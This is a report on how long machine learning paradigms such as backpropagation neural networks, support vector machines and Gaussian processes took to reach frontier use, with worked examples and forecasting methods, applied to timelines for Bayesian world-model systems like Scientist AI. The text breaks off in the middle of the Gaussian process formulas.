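# How long alternative machine learning paradigms have taken to reach the frontier, and what that implies for Bayesian world-model systems

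## The question and how to measure a paradigm's time to maturity

In machine learning, a paradigm is a family of methods with its own way of representing data and learning from it. New paradigms often begin well behind the incumbent, the method that leads on a task when a challenger appears. Some later take over, and others remain little used for decades. How long catching up takes has become a practical question in AI safety, because some researchers want to build a different kind of AI from today's leading systems. It would predict the world with calibrated probabilities (of the events it rates at 70%, about 70% happen) and would not be trained to act on it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed the best-known design, Scientist AI, and LawZero, a nonprofit where he is scientific director, is developing it. Such a system starts years behind. The late start matters little if gaps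 of that size normally close in three or four years, but if they normally take twenty or thirty, the safer design will probably arrive long after the systems it should replace or check.

Most of the methods in this history are either neural networks or rivals to them. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. A large network has billions of weights, and training means finding good values for them. The designer chooses a training objective, which is the quantity that training should make as small (or as large) as possible, such as a penalty for each photograph the network mislabels. Gradient descent then calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the objective and how steeply, moves every weight a little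 in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats. For example, with a single weight w, the objective (w − 3)² and steps of one tenth of the slope, a weight that starts at 0 moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, then to about 1.46, gradually approaching 3, where the objective is zero. To compare methods with very different inner workings, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of scoring.

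A Bayesian world-model system is an AI that learns probabilities over explanations of its data and uses them to answer questions. Suppose a well's water sometimes turns salty, and there is a 10% chance that seawater is seeping in and a 90% chance that the only source is road salt left over from winter. An August sample would be salty 80% of the time with seawater, but only 20% of the time with road salt alone. If an August sample comes back salty, the probability of seawater rises from 10% to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31%. The updated probabilities of the two explanations are the Bayesian posterior. The system uses them to calculate the chance that next August's sample will be salty, which is 0.308 × 0.8 + 0.692 × 0.2, or about 38%, compared with 26% before the test. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a system that would do this for any statement about the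 world. For example, a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and gets back a probability of 0.05. Nobody can list every possible explanation, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate the posterior.

### Forecasting from past cases

In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that Scientist AI would not take a decade, because it stays close to current designs and can reuse their tools. This forecast takes the inside view, which means it is based on the plan itself, including the remaining steps, the resources and the foreseeable obstacles. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo blame this habit for much overoptimism. They write that decision makers tend to treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. A forecast that takes the outside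 view is based instead on how similar ventures turned out.

Kahneman encountered the difference in the 1970s, while leading a team that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls asking everyone, after about a year of work, to write down how much longer the draft would need. All the answers fell between one and a half and two and a half years, including that of Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculum development. Kahneman then asked Fox about other teams that had reached the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that the rest had all needed between seven and ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The book took eight years, and no one ever used it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's second answer a fluke and does not offer it as evidence for the method. The general argument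 is that a well-chosen set of past cases, called a reference class, supplies a baseline prediction, which is what one should expect knowing only the category. The forecaster then adjusts the baseline for details of the case. Someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should start from the city's average and go up on hearing that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. Bengio's point about reusing existing tools is a detail of that sort. It may well justify a shorter estimate than the baseline, but the baseline has to be established first.

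Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar, turned the outside view into a procedure for forecasting large construction projects. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the steps. The forecaster picks a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. The procedure was first used in practice in October 2004, on line 2 of the Edinburgh tram. The promoters had estimated about £320 million, which was a base cost of £255 million plus a quarter for contingencies and optimism. The engineering firm Ove Arup, reviewing the plan, applied the overruns from a class of 46 rail projects, so it did not have to guess which part of the work would go wrong. On that basis, the tram needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget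 and £400 million for an 80% chance. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller markup only if managers had evidence that they estimated costs better than their colleagues on the earlier projects.

Machine learning offers far fewer than 46 comparable cases, and Flyvbjerg concedes that a good class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Later results with the method are mixed even in construction. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favourable results. But in one study, a long-running observation of a Danish public megaproject, the method did not improve the cost estimates. In another, it beat competing methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Narrowing the class improves the resemblance but leaves fewer cases to learn from. The nearest parallel to AI in the review is the fusion power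 plant. No one has ever built one, so researchers estimated its cost from non-fusion projects of similar novelty and complexity. Another study in the review combined both views by taking the reference class as its prior and updating it with a model of the particular project. In simulated cases, this produced smaller errors than either source alone.

A deeper difficulty, which more data would not fix, is that one case belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class chosen. Philosophers usually treat this "reference class problem" as an objection to the frequentist view, on which probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it. Scientist AI is a new training objective for neural networks, a class with some quick successes. It is also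 a Bayesian method that has to approximate a posterior over a vast number of explanations, a class with a slower record. Both descriptions are true, and there is no arithmetic rule for choosing between them. A forecaster can at least name the class and show how much the estimate changes when the class does. Calling a forecast an "outside view" does not require this. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), recommended giving up the phrase because people had stretched it to cover so many other kinds of reasoning. He suggested more precise terms, such as "reference class forecasting", which means estimating a probability from how often similar events happened in similar situations.

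### Three milestones

Comparing waiting times requires agreement on when the wait begins and ends. Energy researchers have struggled with this for longer than AI researchers have. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) timed 13 technologies from invention to widespread use and found a median of 32 years, ranging from 20 (the flat-screen LCD television) to 69 (the car). They had to write their own definitions because the literature had no agreed ones. Earlier authors had set the threshold for wide diffusion anywhere from 1% to 50% of the market. Gross and colleagues counted a technology as widely used from the year in which the number of units in use, or installed capacity for power plants, first reached 20% of its peak.

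The start date makes an even larger difference. Combined-cycle plants, an efficient type of gas-fired power station, took 5 years to spread in the United Kingdom counting from the first commercial plant there in 1990, or 46 counting from the invention in 1949. Part of the longer figure reflects a European restriction on burning gas for electricity between 1975 and 1990, which was unrelated to how well the turbines worked. Solar panels in Germany took 18 years from market entry, or 55 from the first practical silicon cell, and the physical effect behind them had been known since the 1870s.

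*Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), a short essay by Alexander Wissner-Gross for the online magazine Edge, makes a similar count for AI. It takes six celebrated results, including Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and Google's machine translation of 2005, and compares the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset in each. The algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets less than 3, so Wissner-Gross concluded that data may have been the bottleneck. The numbers fit that explanation, but six cases are too few to separate it from others, such as the faster computers that arrived over the same years. The choice of starting point also changes the measured time to maturity. Google's translation system took 17 years if counted from its algorithm and zero if counted from its dataset.

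Honest accounts of how long a method took to mature can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a researcher publishes a method called "ripple learning" in 1990. It recognises a few spoken words, and hardly anyone adopts it. In 2010 another team uses it to beat the incumbent on the main speech recognition benchmark, and by 2015 the best commercial speech systems depend on it.

| Counting from | Counting to | Years |
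|---|---|---|
| the benchmark victory, 2010 | use in the best systems, 2015 | 5 |
| the first paper, 1990 | the benchmark victory, 2010 | 20 |
| the first paper, 1990 | use in the best systems, 2015 | 25 |

An enthusiast can correctly say that ripple learning took five years to dominate its field, and a sceptic that it took twenty-five, because they start counting from different dates. But the five-year figure is useless to someone planning around a method that has not yet won anything. That method may be where ripple learning was in 1990 or at some point in the long period afterwards, and the planner cannot tell which.

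Three milestones mark a paradigm's path to maturity: the proposal, the first win and frontier use. The proposal is the first paper in which the method works in recognisable form. Older mathematics that the method draws on does not count. The first win is a clear victory over the incumbent on a benchmark that the wider field cared about, which rules out toy problems chosen by the inventors. Frontier use means that the method is part of the leading systems of the day, even in a supporting role. For example, a guardrail model, which estimates the harm of another system's proposed output and can block it, would qualify if leading companies used it to check the outputs of their best models.

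The following sections date every case on this scale. Dating still requires judgement, because researchers can disagree about which benchmarks mattered in a given decade. A method may also outperform others at speech years before it does so at images, so a date means little unless the task is specified. The choice of milestone can change an interval by twenty years, whereas a doubtful date usually changes it by a year or two.

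### Cases that are still waiting

Some paradigms have never reached frontier use, so we can give only a minimum for their time to maturity. For example, if a method dates from 1990 and the leading systems still did not use it in 2026, its time to maturity is at least 36 years. Statisticians call such a case censored, because observation stops before the event has happened.

Leaving out censored cases makes waits look shorter than they are. If, for example, three of five paradigms reached the frontier after 10, 15 and 20 years, and the other two have not reached it after 30 and 40, the successes alone average 15 years. Even if the other two reached it tomorrow, the average for all five would be 23. Fox's answer to Kahneman, "seven to ten years", likewise described only the teams that finished. A team at that stage had only about a 60% chance of finishing within ten years, or ever.

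Both of the earlier tallies have this weakness. All six of Wissner-Gross's cases are famous successes, so his tally omits algorithms of the same age that never found a suitable dataset. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies because the successes had good data and were familiar to policymakers. They did include one unfinished case, the LED light bulb, which they date to 1992. In 2016 it made up only 0.6% of bulbs in British homes and had not reached their threshold. They mark it as incomplete, but their median of 32 years counts its 24 years to 2016 as the full duration. If LED bulbs turn out to need 40 years, the median for the same 13 technologies rises to 39.

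A list of successes also makes recent methods look fast. A paradigm proposed in 2016 can appear on a list compiled in 2026 only if it reached frontier use within ten years, and slower ones from the same year are not on the list yet. The list would therefore show shorter waits for newer methods even if progress had not sped up, though it may have.

A paradigm that is still marginal should be counted as censored, with its years so far as a lower bound, even if most researchers have stopped expecting anything from it. Censoring leaves open whether the method is slow or dead. Unlike a curriculum team that disbands, which has clearly failed, a machine learning method can be neglected for years and then return once computers or data are good enough for it.

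## Neural networks from 1986 to 2012

Neural networks were neglected in this way for a long time. Backpropagation, the method used to train today's systems, became widely known in 1986, and by 1996 banks were using networks trained with it to read cheques. Neural networks did not beat the leading methods for recognising speech and photographs until 2011 and 2012.

### Backpropagation

Gradient descent needs the slope of the error for every weight. This slope is easy to find for weights that lead straight to the output. It is harder to find for weights further back, because the training examples give the right answer for the output but not for the hidden units in the middle. Estimating the slopes by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would take a million reruns per training step for a network with a million weights. Backpropagation finds all the slopes with one pass forward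 through the network and one pass back. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described it in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a four-page paper in *Nature*.

An example network has one input, two hidden units (A and B) and one output unit. A unit whose weighted inputs add up to x outputs y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The input and the correct output are both 1. The weights from the input to A and B are 1 and −1, and the weights from A and B to the output are 1 and −2.

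1. Run the network forward. A has a total of 1 and passes on 0.731. B has a total of −1 and passes on 0.269. The output unit's total is 1 × 0.731 − 2 × 0.269 = 0.193, so the output is 0.548. The error is half the squared distance from the correct answer, ½ × (0.548 − 1)² = 0.102.
2. Find the slope at the output unit. The error changes with the output at a rate of 0.548 − 1 = −0.452, and the output changes with the unit's total at a rate of y(1 − y) = 0.248. Their product is −0.112, so raising the total would lower the error.
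3. Find the slopes for the weights into the output unit. Each is −0.112 times the number that travels along that connection, which gives −0.082 for the weight from A and −0.030 for the weight from B.
4. Go back one layer. Multiplying −0.112 by the weights 1 and −2 gives −0.112 for A and 0.224 for B, so the error would fall if A's output rose or B's fell. Each hidden unit's own rate of change, y(1 − y), is 0.197, which turns these figures into −0.022 and 0.044. Because the input is 1, these are also the slopes for the weights into A and B.
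5. Subtract each slope from its weight. The four weights become 1.022, −1.044, 1.082 and −1.970. On the next forward pass the output is 0.570 and the error 0.092.

A deeper network repeats step 4 for every additional layer.

Rumelhart and colleagues showed that hidden units trained by backpropagation come to represent useful features of a task. One of their networks learned to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical, using only two hidden units, after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Another learned facts such as "Colin has an aunt" about an English family and an Italian family whose family trees had the same structure. They trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. One hidden unit learned to distinguish the English from the Italians and another to represent a person's generation, although the inputs contained neither piece of information.

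The mathematics was older. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa worked out the backward calculation in 1970 as a way to trace rounding errors, and Paul Werbos proposed a version for learning systems in a 1974 thesis. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue, cites both men among the algorithm's sources. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that David Parker and Yann LeCun had found variants independently. This report still counts from 1986, because a proposal has to show the method working in recognisable form, and the 1986 paper did so for hidden units in a way that many researchers then took up. Starting from Werbos would add 12 years to every interval below, and starting from Linnainmaa would add 16.

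### Digits and cheques

The first practical success came quickly, in 1989, when LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. It was a convolutional network, which slides a small grid of weights across the image to detect the same feature everywhere. Reusing weights in this way reduces the number needed, and the whole network had under 10,000. Training on 7,291 small greyscale images took three days on a workstation, and the network then misread 5% of 2,007 new digits. Such a system is more useful if it can pass difficult cases to a person. According to Wikipedia's history of LeNet, as the series became known, the 1990 version made errors on only 1% of postal digits while rejecting about 9%.

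Banks had a similar use for it. In 1998 LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio (who now proposes Scientist AI) and Patrick Haffner described a cheque reader built around LeNet. NCR had been selling it to American banks since June 1996, and it read millions of cheques a day. On business cheques it read 82% of the amounts correctly, got 1% wrong and left 17% to human clerks. Banks considered such a machine worth buying if it read half the cheques while getting 1% wrong.

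Backpropagation was in commercial use ten years after it was proposed, but it was not the leading method in machine learning. During the 1990s, many researchers moved to support vector machines, which had firmer mathematical foundations, and most people working on images still designed features by hand.

### What held neural networks back

The slope shrinks as it passes back through the layers, which makes networks with many layers hard to train. In the example, it was −0.112 at the output unit but only −0.022 after passing through hidden unit A. The factor y(1 − y) can never exceed 0.25, so if the weights are around 1, each additional layer divides the slope by at least four. After ten layers, less than a millionth of it remains, and the early layers barely learn. Larger weights don't reliably solve the problem, because they push units towards 0 or 1, where y(1 − y) is close to zero. Sepp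 Hochreiter analysed this "vanishing gradient" problem in a 1991 thesis. It persists on modern hardware. *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas, 2016) describes an eight-layer network, made of the units from the 1986 paper, whose error never began to fall when it was trained on 1.2 million photographs.

Labelled data were also scarce. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that until the late 2000s, most collections of labelled images held only tens of thousands. Mishkin and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data by training a network similar to the 2012 winner on random subsets of that winner's training images. The network identified 47.1% of test images correctly when trained on all 1.2 million images, 39.3% when trained on 400,000, and 30.5% when trained on 200,000. Even the smallest subset was several times larger than most earlier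 collections.

Ordinary processors were too slow to train large neural networks, even to recognise handwritten digits. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained their best network in 114.5 hours on a graphics card, which ran backpropagation 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Without the card, training would have taken about six months. They estimated that processors in the 1990s were at most a twentieth as fast as those in 2010, so the same training would have taken about ten years then. *How Small is Big Enough?*, a history of the field's datasets by Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024), describes data as the main bottleneck from the 1990s onwards and computing power as another that lasted until the 2010s. It quotes Jeff Dean of Google, who recalled that early computers could handle only "small, almost toy-sized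 problems".

With results like these, many researchers lost interest. In their prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that many had wrongly concluded that a deep network could not learn from random initial weights. They also recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks, which the reviewers thought gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research gave the remaining enthusiasts modest funding. Souza and colleagues describe how it paid for fellowships, meetings and summer schools where Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Bengio could keep the work going and recruit students.

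Neglect also slowed data collection. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet, which grew to more than 15 million labelled photographs, when most of the field worked with very little data. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that Li pursued it for over two years despite discouraging advice and some strain on her research budget. Few people paid attention to ImageNet in the first couple of years after its release in 2009.

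### Graphics cards and speech

Manufacturers designed graphics cards (GPUs) for video games, but the cards' many simple parallel processors also suit neural networks, which consist largely of multiplications that can run at the same time. Researchers ran small networks on GPUs in 2005, when they had to express the calculations as drawing operations. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write for its GPUs in a language close to C. Two years later, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford trained deep belief networks (stacks of layers that learn from unlabelled data) up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core processor. For a network with 100 million weights, this reduced the training time from several weeks to about a day.

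Cireşan and colleagues then tested whether the old method had only lacked computing power. They used plain backpropagation, no convolutions and a type of unit from the 1990s. Their largest network had 12 million weights, and slight random distortions of the training images gave it almost unlimited new examples. On MNIST, a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, it misread 35, while the best earlier methods, both more complex, had misread 39 and 40. In 2011 the same group's *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* reported 31 errors from several such networks combined. The single network's lead of four digits in 10,000 is too small to prove superiority, but matching the best methods with an algorithm the group called "ancient" suggested that much of the delay had been due to inadequate hardware.

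Other competitions gave clearer results. In 2009 Alex Graves used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to win three contests in reading connected handwriting, each in a different language. The networks had a design from 1997 that keeps gradients from vanishing. Graves's former supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, wrote in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) that he believed these were the first official pattern recognition contests that any deep network had won.

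The dominant method in speech recognition was the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unobserved states. A separate statistical component scores how well each short slice of sound fits each state. Neural networks entered the field by replacing only this component. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton reported a 23.0% error rate on TIMIT, a benchmark for identifying individual speech sounds, where the best earlier result was 24.4%. A much larger gain came in 2011 on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls. A system built by Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft got 18.5% of words wrong, compared with 27.4% for a well-tuned conventional system trained on the same 309 hours of speech. By 2012 Google was using neural networks for voice recognition on Android phones.

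### AlexNet

The decisive test for photographs was the annual ImageNet competition. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network that became known as AlexNet. It had eight layers, 650,000 units and 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as LeCun's 1989 network. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each.

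Krizhevsky and colleagues report a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which combined several classifiers built on hand-designed image features. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger set of 15 million ImageNet images. Without the extra images, an average of five networks scored 16.4% and a single network 18.2%, so AlexNet would have won comfortably using only the contest's own data.

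Two of AlexNet's ingredients were new. The first was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the total of its weighted inputs if that total is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is exactly 1 for any positive total, so the unit itself does not shrink the gradient. In a small test network, ReLUs reached the same training error six times faster than units using tanh, an S-shaped curve common since the 1980s. The second was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers for each training example. This keeps units from relying too heavily on one another and reduces overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images but poorly on new ones.

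### Would 1989 methods have won in 2012?

On digits, Cireşan's result shows that the old recipe was nearly enough. The main addition was distorted training images, a technique that others had refined in 2003. ImageNet was harder. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), Hinton and his Toronto colleagues first described dropout and tested an early version of their ImageNet network with and without it. The network's first guess was wrong on 48.6% of images without dropout and 42.4% with it. The record at the time was 45.7%, held by a method with hand-designed features. So even with 2012 data and hardware, that network would not have beaten the record without dropout, which was invented the same year.

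Older units would also have lowered accuracy. When Mishkin and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in their AlexNet-like network with tanh units, accuracy fell from 47.1% to 40.1%. AlexNet's final lead over the earlier record was 8.2 points on first guesses. If the losses from removing dropout (6.2 points) and ReLUs (7 points) roughly add up, a network built from 1989 parts would have finished about five points behind that record. The losses were measured on different networks and may partly overlap, but the old methods would probably not have won in 2012.

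But they might not have needed to wait much longer. Mishkin and colleagues also found that making their network four times wider raised its accuracy by 9.2 points and required roughly sixteen times the computation. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At that pace, the same money would buy sixteen times the computing power after four to six years, so a wide network of tanh units might have caught up in the second half of the 2010s. This rough guess may be optimistic, because wider networks overfit more and the old recipe lacked dropout.

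The reverse experiment applies later methods to an early network. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites a reconstruction of LeCun's 1989 network by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. Using modern techniques and no additional data, he reduced its mistakes on 2,007 test digits from 82 to 32. Using the old techniques with seven times as many training images reduced them only to 54, and combining the two changes reduced them to 24. The modern techniques would have been practical in 1989, since they would have lengthened training from three days to about twelve. They would have given the post office a better digit reader, but they would not have made it possible to recognize ordinary photographs.

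Karpathy also found that replacing tanh with ReLUs made little difference on its own in such a small network. Someone who tried ReLUs in 1989 might well have dropped them. Slow computers also held back algorithms, because some improvements are visible only at a scale that nobody could test yet.

Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher, gives data most of the credit. Mihai, in *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, describes a lecture in which Efros recalled reviewing a paper by Google researchers who had used a neural network to work out where photographs were taken. At his request, they compared it with a much simpler method, which finds the most similar stored photographs, using the same amount of data. The simpler method did about as well. The ImageNet dataset made the 2012 contest possible, but it cannot explain why AlexNet made far fewer errors than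 the runner-up, which had the same 1.2 million images.

Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the share of credit belonging to algorithms depends on the target accuracy. With more computing power, an old method can reach an easy target, which makes algorithms look unimportant, but it may be unable to reach a hard one at any realistic scale. Using a statistical model of progress on ImageNet after 2012, they attribute 65% of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a well-known successor, to algorithms and 35% to computing power. For BiT-L, a later and much larger network, the shares are 41% for algorithms, 47% for computing power and 12% for data.

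Most of the 26 years from 1986 to 2012 passed before neural networks had the computers and labelled images they needed. The ImageNet contest began in 2010, and the graphics cards that trained AlexNet went on sale that November. AlexNet won the contest less than two years later. Missing algorithms and lack of interest can therefore directly account for only about two of those 26 years, though more interest might have produced large datasets somewhat earlier.

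### The three milestones

The proposal dates from 1986. The later milestones depend on the task.

| Task | First win | Frontier use | Years from proposal to frontier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading cheques | no shared benchmark | 1996 | 10 |
| Recognising speech | 2011 | 2012 | 26 |
| Recognising photographs | 2012 | 2014 | 28 |

Krizhevsky and colleagues write that computer vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two of AlexNet, so this report dates frontier use to 2014. The dates for photograph classification are the most suitable for comparison with other paradigms, because AlexNet's win changed opinion well beyond that task. By these dates, the first win came in 2012, 26 years after the 1986 proposal, and frontier use followed two years later.

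## Support vector machines and Gaussian processes

While neural networks lacked enough data and computing power, many researchers preferred kernel methods, which compare each new example with stored training examples. The support vector machine (SVM), a kernel method for sorting things into classes, clearly won a benchmark six years after its first paper. Fourteen years after that win, AlexNet, a neural network, took the lead in photograph recognition. The Gaussian process, a kernel method that predicts numbers and attaches an uncertainty to each, has never been part of the leading AI systems, although scientists and engineers still rely on it.

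### Kernels

The simplest classifiers separate two classes with a straight line. Suppose class A contains the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates them, but the product of the two coordinates does, because it is 1 for both points in A and −1 for both points in B. More generally, a program can compute many such products, called features, for each point and look for a flat boundary in the space of features.

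The lists of features soon become too long to write out. An image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 values. For such an image, *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) gives about 33,000 features for products of two pixels and about a billion for products of four.

A kernel is a function that gets around this. It takes two points and returns the dot product of their feature lists (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) without building the lists. The square of the ordinary dot product is one example:

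(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²

The right-hand side is the dot product of the lists (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²) and (z₁², √2z₁z₂, z₂²). For the points (1, 2) and (3, 1), the ordinary dot product is 5, so the kernel gives 25. Computing the lists first gives the same answer. They are (1, 2.83, 4) and (9, 4.24, 1), and their dot product is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25.

To classify a new point, a program can add the point's kernel values with the two points in A, subtract its kernel values with the two points in B, and divide by 8. This gives the training points in A a score of 1 and those in B a score of −1. The point (3, 1) has a kernel value of 16 with each point in A and 4 with each point in B, so its score is (32 − 8)/8 = 3, which puts it in class A. The score always equals the product of the point's coordinates, although the program never computes that feature directly.

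### The widest margin

Many boundaries can separate the same training examples, and some of them do badly on new ones. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, combined kernels with a rule for choosing: take the boundary that is farthest from the nearest training examples. Let φ(x) be the feature list of example x, w a list of weights, b a constant, and y the correct class, written as 1 or −1. The algorithm makes |w|², the sum of the squared weights, as small as possible while keeping

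y(w · φ(x) + b) ≥ 1

for every training example. The empty band between the classes is 2/|w| wide, so smaller weights mean a wider band. In the example above, it is 2.83 wide. Only the examples on the edge of the band, the support vectors, determine where the boundary goes. Cortes and Vapnik later added a "soft margin" for classes that overlap. It lets some examples fall inside the band or on the wrong side, at a price that the user sets.

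Boser and colleagues explained why a classifier with a billion features need not overfit. They considered what happens when one training example is left out and the retrained classifier is tested on it. If that example was not a support vector, the boundary does not move and the classifier still labels the example correctly. The error rate in this test therefore cannot exceed the share of examples that are support vectors, however many features there are. In Cortes and Vapnik's tests on 7,300 handwritten digits, classifiers using products of seven pixels had about 10¹⁶ features but only 190 support vectors on average, or 2.6% of the examples.

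### Why SVMs spread quickly

Training an SVM is a convex problem, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is worse than the best one, and two researchers who use the same data and settings get the same classifier. The main settings are the kernel and the penalty for errors. A neural network's result also depends on its random starting weights, the size of the training steps, and the number and width of its layers, and choosing these well took experience.

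SVMs also suited the computers and datasets of the 1990s. Boser and colleagues trained one boundary for each of the ten digits, and each took less than five minutes on a workstation. LeCun's 1989 network had taken three days to train. Guyon, Boser and Vapnik reported in *Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-dimension Classifiers* that even classifiers with very many features could learn from small amounts of data, which was all that most researchers had.

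Cortes and Vapnik compared SVMs with other methods on 2,000 test digits from American post.

| Classifier | Digits misread |
|---|---|
| Decision trees | 16–17% |
| SVM with single pixels as features | 12.0% |
| Best two-layer neural network | 6.6% |
| LeNet-1, a convolutional network | 5.1% |
| SVM with products of two to seven pixels | 4.2–4.7% |
| People | 2.5% |

The best SVM made about 18 fewer mistakes than LeNet-1, too small a difference to show much about which method was better, and Cortes and Vapnik had straightened and smoothed the images first. On a larger collection, with 60,000 training digits and no such preparation, their SVM misread 1.1%, as did LeNet-4, a newer network designed for digits. The SVM had no built-in knowledge of images and would have scored the same if the pixels of every image had been shuffled in the same way. Matching a specialised network was impressive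 for a general method, but the SVM did not clearly outperform it.

It also took a lot of computation to run. The ten classifiers in the larger test had about 18,000 support vectors between them. Comparing a new digit with each of these, over 784 pixels, takes about 14 million multiplications, whereas LeNet-5, the 1998 network, needed about 400,000. An SVM usually gains support vectors as its training set grows, so more data makes it slower to use, while a neural network of fixed size takes the same time per digit however much data it was trained on.

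### Text and photographs

The SVM's clear win came in 1998 on sorting documents by topic, as Joachims reported in *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines*. He represented each document by how often each of about 10,000 words appeared in it. Other methods often had to discard most of the words to avoid overfitting, but the SVM could use them all. Joachims compared it with four standard methods on Reuters news stories and on medical abstracts from the Ohsumed collection. He measured precision, the share of documents placed in a category that belong there, and recall, the share of documents belonging there that the method finds. Lowering the threshold for assigning documents to a category usually raises recall and reduces precision, and the score is the value at which they are equal.

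On the medical abstracts, the SVM scored 66.0. The best older method, which copies the labels of the most similar training documents, scored 59.1 and did worse than the SVM in all 23 categories. On the news stories, the SVM scored 86.4 and the next-best method 82.3. Joachims gave the older methods an advantage by reporting their scores at whichever settings worked best on the test documents, while he chose the SVM's settings from the training data alone. He did not test neural networks, although *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization* (1998), from Microsoft, lists two earlier attempts to use them for this task.

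By 2007, the best image-recognition systems used SVMs. That year, an SVM-based entry came first in 19 of 20 categories in the PASCAL contest, then a leading test of object recognition. The leading entries in the first ImageNet contest in 2010 also used SVMs, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). In all these systems, the SVM was only the last stage and worked on hand-designed features such as edges and textures.

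AlexNet ended this period in 2012, and by 2013 the vast majority of ImageNet entries were deep convolutional networks. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

Dataset size seems to have mattered a great deal. In 2012 an SVM-based system still won all 20 categories of the PASCAL contest, which supplied about 11,500 labelled photographs. ImageNet supplied 1.2 million. Comparing every pair of those would take more than a trillion kernel values, and one of the leading entries in ImageNet's 2010 contest used a linear SVM, which has no kernel and so lacks much of what made SVMs distinctive. A fixed kernel also measures similarity the same way however much data it receives, while a neural network can use extra data to learn better features.

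### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, meaning it assigns probabilities to whole curves before any data are observed. Under this prior, the function's values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions). The kernel gives the covariance of each pair of values, which expresses how closely they should agree. Observations then lower the probability of curves that pass far from them.

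For this model the Bayesian posterior has an exact formula. Suppose there are n observations with values y and random measurement error of variance σ². Let K be the n-by-n table of kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs, and k* the list of kernel values between a new input x* and each observed one. If the prior mean is zero, the prediction at x* is a normal distribution with

mean = k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

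variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

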